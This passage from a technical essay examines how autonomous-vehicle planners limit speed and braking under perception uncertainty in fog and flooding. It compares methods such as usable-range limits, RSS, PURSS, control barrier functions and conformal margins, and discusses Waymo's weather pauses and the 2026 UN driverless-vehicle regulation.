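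The planner has to use the detection range for the hardest-to-detect object likely to be in the road. In the earlier example of fog with V = 50 m, the lidar detected a bright surface at 26 m and a dark one at 17.5 m. A planner that assumed a range of 26 m and braking at 6 m/s² would allow 54 km/h. A vehicle travelling at that speed would still be moving at about 36 km/h when it hit a person in a dark coat.

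Waiting for a tracker to confirm an object adds to t. The next table keeps R at 25 m and uses the average delays at ten frames per second for two detection probabilities p_D:

| Confirmation rule | Average delay | Limit at 6 m/s² | Limit at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 52 km/h | 44 km/h |
| Three in a row, p_D = 0.9 | 0.4 s | 46 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Three in total, p_D = 0.4 | 0.75 s | 41 km/h | 36 km/h |
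| Fixed wait | 1.0 s | 38 km/h | 34 km/h |
| Three in a row, p_D = 0.4 | 2.4 s | 26 km/h | 24 km/h |

The average confirmation delay is too optimistic for a safety limit, because many confirmations take longer. If confirmation requires three detections in total, p_D = 0.4, and frames are independent, 99% of confirmations arrive within 1.8 seconds. Using that delay instead of the average lowers the speed limit from 41 to 30 km/h with braking at 6 m/s². If a team measures R as the distance at which tracks are already confirmed, t should exclude the confirmation delay, which would otherwise be counted twice.

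The formula also assumes that the vehicle is already at the right speed. A car that enters a fog bank at 90 km/h and slows at 2 m/s² needs about 100 m to reach 52 km/h. Until then, it cannot stop in time for an object that first appears 25 m ahead.

### Weighing the cost of braking

The speed limit applies whether or not the sensors report anything. For a reported object, the planner also has to decide how strongly to react. The simplest rule compares expected costs. If p is the probability that the object exists, the vehicle should brake when:

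p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_false, or p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

The probability threshold for braking is C_false / (C_false + C_miss), where C_miss is the extra harm from not braking for a real object and C_false is the harm from braking when nothing is there. If C_miss is 99 times C_false, the threshold is 0.01, far below the YOLO demonstration's default of 0.25.

With more than two possible actions, the planner picks the one with the lowest expected cost. The costs here are invented to show the method:

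| Action | Cost if an object is there | Cost if the road is free |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 100 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 20 |

Slowing down becomes the best choice when the probability that an obstacle is real reaches about 0.1%, and hard braking becomes the best choice at 17%. A faint cluster with a 5% chance of being real therefore justifies slowing down but not hard braking. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If 20% of boxes with a score of 0.10 are correct, a planner that uses the raw score will slow down when it should brake hard.

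Expected cost can also cover missed objects if the planner assigns a probability to the presence of undetected people. Near a crossing, the probability that someone is in the lane might be 0.2% before any sensor data arrives. After one empty frame, it falls to 0.02% if p_D = 0.9, and the vehicle can continue. In fog with p_D = 0.4, it falls only to 0.12%, just above the threshold for slowing down. The starting probability is hard to choose because a small change in it reverses the decision.

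### Chance constraints

A chance constraint sets a limit on risk directly, so the planner does not have to price a collision against a minute's delay. For a measured distance d and a required stopping distance D(v), it demands:

P(d_true < D(v)) ≤ δ

If the measurement error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this condition becomes d − zσ ≥ D(v), where z depends on δ. If the pedestrian is detected 30 m ahead with σ = 2 m and the car brakes at 6 m/s², then δ = 0.001 gives z = 3.1. The planner therefore uses a distance of 23.8 m, which limits the speed to 51 km/h. With δ = 10⁻⁹, z is 6.0, the distance is 18 m and the limit is 43 km/h.

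The stricter figure depends on errors too rare for any test set to measure. A normal distribution also leaves out some causes of large errors. In the earlier example, a parked car hid the pedestrian's legs and the camera placed her at 38 m instead of 20 m, an error of nine standard deviations under the distribution used here.

The constraint can also account for a low existence probability r by requiring r·P(d_true < D(v)) ≤ δ. With r = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, this raises the speed limit only from 51 to 54 km/h. But if r falls below δ, the constraint no longer limits speed, so an overconfident tracker could remove this protection by ruling out a person too soon.

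Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, apply the idea to the whole safety envelope, the space that a vehicle must keep free. They limit the probability that the applied envelope is smaller than the one a vehicle with perfect perception would use. This limit accounts for errors in speed as well as position, but it accounts for missed objects only if the assumed distribution includes objects that the sensors have not reported.

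### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The envelope that Bernhard and colleagues start from is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns the legal duty of care into distances and responses. A vehicle cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it, so the aim is that it never causes a collision. When following another vehicle, it must keep at least this distance:

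d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the response time. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a_acc during that time, after which it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, d_min is zero. For a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the stopping distance in the usable-range limit.

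Suppose both cars are travelling at 72 km/h. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² (a_acc) during its 0.5 s response time (ρ), then brakes at 6 m/s² or more (b_min). If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s² (b_max), the safe following distance is 22 m. On ice, the rear car might manage only 2 m/s². If the calculation must still allow for the front car braking at 8 m/s², the distance grows to about 96 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that people would not want to use a vehicle that always kept such a worst-case distance, and proposes dividing driving conditions into narrow sets, each with its own proven limits. If both cars are known to be on ice and the front one can brake at no more than 3 m/s², the distance falls to 54 m. The remaining risk is that the software picks the wrong set.

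RSS guarantees that no collision occurs if everyone follows its rules, a condition that *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls unrealistic. Czarnecki points out in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* that RSS also assumes perfect perception. If the obstacle list omits a pedestrian, the vehicle can keep an RSS-compliant distance from every listed obstacle and still hit her.

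Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues address this in *PURSS* (2020), an extension of RSS to uncertain perception. Perception no longer outputs one version of the scene but a set S of credible versions, which should contain the true one except with probability δ. An action u is allowed only if it is safe in all of them:

u ∈ Safe(s) for every s in S

The planner treats an uncertain distance as an interval and an uncertain class as a broader class. If an object 25 to 28 m ahead could be either a parked car or one moving at up to 5 m/s, the vehicle must be able to stop for a parked car at 25 m. In Tempe, Uber's software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". A set of possibilities could have kept the predicted paths for all three, and the planner would then have had to account for the one that crossed the vehicle's lane.

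Czarnecki's 2019 slides set stricter requirements for detecting an obstruction than for classifying it. Determining whether something obstructs the lane, and where, requires an error probability of 10⁻⁹ and an accuracy of 5 cm at all times. Determining whether the obstruction is a stationary object or a vehicle to follow requires an error probability of only 10⁻⁴ and an accuracy of 25 cm and 0.5 m/s, 90% of the time. When the vehicle can't tell which it is, it treats the obstruction as something to stop for.

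This approach can cover missed objects, because the set can include a version of the scene with an obstacle that no sensor reported. But if the software always includes that version, the vehicle never moves, and if it relies on the detector to decide when to include it, it will miss what the detector misses. The best of Mahin and colleagues' YOLO models missed 45% of people even in clear weather, far more than one error in a billion. Czarnecki concluded that no one could assure learned perception to the level that collision avoidance needs, and that it was useful mainly for anticipating risks earlier.

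The original RSS paper proposes using redundant sensing subsystems to reach 10⁻⁹ fatal errors per hour. It calculates that proving this rate by driving would take about 30 billion miles, whereas a team could validate the subsystems with roughly 100,000 hours of recordings. Two subsystems that each fail once in 30,000 cases fail together about once in a billion, but only if their failures are independent, and they are least independent in fog.

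### Barrier functions and bounded errors

RSS checks whether a situation is safe. A control barrier function instead adjusts the steering and braking commands continuously so that the vehicle stays within a safe set. The engineer defines a function h of the vehicle's state x that is zero or positive when the vehicle is safe, and the controller must satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero at h = 0 and rises with h, so h may shrink quickly while the vehicle is far from danger but must stop shrinking at the boundary.

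Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a safety margin for a state estimate x̂ that is wrong by at most ε. With u for the control command, the condition becomes:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u − ε·(k₁ + k₂·‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The first two terms give the estimated rate of change of h, from the vehicle's own motion and from the command. The constants k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly an error in the estimate could change the result. Large commands can require extra margin, because their effect may depend on a state that the controller can only estimate.

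In a simplified example, the controller sets the car's speed v directly. To keep the car at least 5 m from an obstacle, let h = d − 5, and let α(h) = 0.5·h per second. The condition is then v ≤ 0.5·(d̂ − 5 − ε), which treats the obstacle as closer than estimated by the largest possible error, ε. If the estimated distance d̂ is 25 m, the car may drive at 36 km/h with perfect perception and at 31 km/h if the estimate could be up to 3 m off.

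Dean and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated Segway. Its guarantee requires a known bound on the error and assumes that every measurement corresponds to exactly one state. A pedestrian whose echoes all fall below the lidar's threshold produces the same measurement as an empty road, so the second assumption fails for missed objects. Dean and colleagues also note that when no command satisfies the condition, engineers often let the controller violate it with a large penalty. This keeps the controller running, but the guarantee doesn't hold while the condition is violated.

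### Conformal margins around obstacles

Where nobody knows a strict bound on the error, conformal prediction can estimate a margin from labelled examples. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) encloses each obstacle in an ellipsoid and enlarges it so that:

P(all the obstacle's true points lie inside) ≥ 1 − δ

A barrier function then keeps the robot outside the enlarged shape. For a vehicle, a 1 m margin would shorten the distance to a pedestrian by 1 m and push the path 1 m farther to the side.

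If a margin covers each obstacle 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it covers all ten pedestrians in a group only 35% of the time. *KEPT* (2026) describes an earlier method that avoids this by taking the worst error from each calibration environment, so that the margin covers every obstacle in an environment with the chosen probability. Such a method counts a missed object as a very large error. If the detector finds a litter bin but misses a pedestrian 3 m away, the bin's margin has to grow by 3 m to cover her. Frequent misses would therefore enlarge all the margins until the vehicle could hardly move, and the method cannot add a margin when the detector reports nothing at all.

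*KEPT* also points out that earlier conformal planners don't account for the distance a car needs to brake when a map update moves the safety margin. Suppose a car travelling at 52 km/h needs 25 m to stop, and the edge of the margin is exactly 25 m ahead. If the next frame moves the edge to 22 m, the car can no longer stop in time, even though both margins were correct when the software calculated them. The planner needs either extra distance to allow for such revisions or a path on which the car can always stop within space already measured as free.

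Weather undermines the coverage guarantee, which assumes exchangeability, meaning that calibration data and new data are alike. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) acknowledges that real deployments rarely meet this assumption and includes an adaptive planner for short-range navigation. Adaptive methods widen the margin after recent errors. This works for predicted paths because the software can compare each prediction with where the person actually is a second later. If the detector never finds a person, the software has no prediction to check and cannot adjust for the miss.

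Two newer methods address missed detections more directly. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) describe a shield, which is software that blocks a proposed action if it could be unsafe. They use labelled data to estimate how often perception gives each wrong output, and give each estimate as a confidence interval instead of a single rate. If a detector missed 10 of 100 pedestrians, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 5% to 18%. Three independent misses in a row have a probability of 0.1% at a 10% miss rate and nearly 0.6% at 18%. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) gives probabilistic bounds on how often a robot completes its route safely despite failed detections. It treats correlation between successive observations as the main technical difficulty, as it is for a tracker in fog.

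### Assuming someone is behind the van

None of these methods helps with a person completely hidden by a van unless the planner assumes that someone might be there. One of the five rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires caution where visibility is limited. The planner places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the hidden area and checks that the vehicle could respond safely if the pedestrian stepped out.

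Suppose the gap between the van and the vehicle's path is y, and she walks across it at speed w. She appears when the vehicle is some distance from her line. If the vehicle can stop before that line, it does. Otherwise it has to pass the line before she reaches its path, after y/w seconds. The worst case is a vehicle only just too close to stop, which gives:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ v·y/w, or v ≤ 2a·(y/w − t)

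With a = 6 m/s² and t = 0.5 s, the limits are:

| Gap to the van | Walking, 1.4 m/s | Running, 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 9 km/h | No safe speed |
| 1.5 m | 25 km/h | No safe speed |
| 2.0 m | 40 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 3.0 m | 71 km/h | 22 km/h |

Moving half a metre away from a row of parked cars can therefore do more to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out from between them than a large reduction in speed. The formula ensures only that the front of the vehicle passes before she reaches its path, so she could still walk into its side.

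A planner that assumed a running child behind every parked car could not use most city streets. In RSS, parameters determine what the planner assumes about hidden pedestrians. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, these parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". For example, a planner could assume runners near a school and walkers elsewhere.

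The planner can treat fog in a similar way, regarding the road beyond the usable range as hidden and assuming that an object is just past the boundary. If the object is stationary, this again gives the speed limit set by the usable range. If it is an oncoming car in the same lane, the range has to cover both vehicles' stopping distances.

The methods differ most in what they do about objects that the sensors have not reported:

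| Method | Error in position | Missed object |
|---|---|---|
| Usable-range speed limit | Through the margin m | Yes, if the detector finds it within R |
| Expected cost | If the costs depend on position | If the planner assumes a probability |
| Chance constraint | Yes, with the right error distribution | Only if the distribution includes it |
| RSS | No | No |
| PURSS | Yes, as an interval | If the credible set includes it |
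| Measurement-robust barrier function | Yes, up to ε | No |
| Conformal margin | Yes, for data like the calibration data | Hardly |
| Assumed road users | No | Yes in hidden areas, no in plain view |

Most of these approaches fail when a pedestrian is in plain view but the detector misses her in every frame. A planner would slow down for her only if it allowed for undetected people in visible space, and it would then also have to slow down on many empty roads.

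### From slowing down to staying off the road

The first response to a shrinking usable range is to slow down, because this doesn't require identifying what is in the road. The second is to add clearance. Ning and colleagues' shuttle keeps a sideways distance of half its own width plus an amount that depends on the object's class, with more for pedestrians and cyclists. Lengthwise, it adds the braking distance v²/(2a). When a pedestrian is on a crosswalk, it treats the full width of the road as blocked until the pedestrian has left. The braking term leaves out reaction time, and a 0.5-second reaction at 30 km/h adds another 4 m. Because clearance depends on class, an unidentified cluster should get the same clearance as a pedestrian. Otherwise, failing to recognise a person would also reduce that person's protection.

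Handing over control takes time and is possible only in vehicles that have a driver. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the scene, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 m, far more than a usable range of 25 m. The vehicle therefore has to request the handover before the range shrinks to 25 m, and slow down while it waits. NHTSA alleges late warnings in the Tesla investigation.

A driverless vehicle has to stop by itself, preferably off the road. It needs little detection range to drive slowly to a better stopping place. At 15 km/h, it can stop within 3.5 m when braking at 6 m/s², and it covers 300 m in 72 seconds. The last response is not to start the trip, a decision that relies on forecasts as well as on detecting degraded perception.

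Waymo monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Its robotaxis drive in heavy rain, but the company may pause service when rain is intense or flash floods are possible. The statements quoted in the article don't give the rainfall rate or visibility at which it pauses service, so outsiders cannot compare the policy with a limit based on usable range.

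Waymo has changed its policy after failures. On 20 April 2026, floodwater in San Antonio swept away an empty Waymo that had driven into it. The company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, and in May it paused service in six southern cities. It also began limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur. Also in May, it took its cars off freeways while continuing street service, to improve its software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

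A vehicle that follows the speed formula can still drive into floodwater, even if its usable range for pedestrians and cars is known exactly. The detector and ground removal may both fail to distinguish a flat sheet of water from road.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco only after its cars had become stuck in flooded streets. Five days later, it paused service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived, so its cars would not have to find a safe place to stop in a flood. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company: "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." In Denver, where Waymo launched in September, it was still testing its cars in snow.

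### What the rules require

The first global rules for driverless vehicles leave most of these decisions to the manufacturer. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, and must monitor its vehicles in use.

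It also has to define the system's operating conditions, including weather and lighting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft. A session report collected with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) notes that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer would therefore probably have to justify its own speed for a given visibility. The usable-range formula would suit that justification if the manufacturer published, or at least submitted, measured values of R for each condition.

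An earlier European draft was more specific about what manufacturers should declare. A commented version from the European Commission (2021) lists the minimum range of vision in fog, maximum rainfall, maximum water depth, and limits for snow and ice. A declared water depth would have been relevant to Waymo's flooding incidents, but only if the vehicle could measure the depth.

The global regulation does not automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it and must notify the UN forum if it cannot.

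### Needless braking and dangerous stops

These limits are more likely to reduce hard braking for objects that aren't there than to increase it, because a slower vehicle has time to check a detection before braking. With a usable range of 25 m, a vehicle at 52 km/h has to brake at 6 m/s² as soon as anything appears. At 30 km/h, it can wait one second for the tracker to confirm the object and still stop by braking at 2.8 m/s².

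Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn, however, that overly defensive driving confuses other drivers and blocks traffic, and Czarnecki concedes that even RSS is more cautious than people are, for example when merging. A vehicle doing 33 km/h on a snowy motorway may be safe from what lies ahead but not from a lorry coming up behind at 80 km/h. If it drove faster than its usable range allows, it would risk hitting something ahead instead. Such a vehicle should leave the motorway early or not enter it, so a limit on speed needs a rule about where to drive.

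The second objection, that cautious vehicles stop in dangerous places, is better supported. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one car that stood in a flooded crosswalk while traffic drove around it, and another that idled in the middle of a road while its passenger was told to stay inside. According to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026), a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 halted Waymo cars in the middle of streets, and at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. Weather and power cuts affect a whole fleet at once, so many cars can stop together and block a city's emergency routes, even if one stopped car would be harmless.

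Stopping in the lane is sometimes still the least bad choice, such as when every sensor has failed. In most other cases the vehicle could drive slowly to the kerb or a side street, if the planner has kept such a place within reach and the software treats an unsafe stop as a failure. Reporting rules could encourage this. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April submission to the UN working group, pointed out that the draft regulation did not require manufacturers to report a completed stop in an unsafe location and did not define what makes a location unsafe. Under that wording, a robotaxi that stopped in a flooded intersection could count as having responded correctly.
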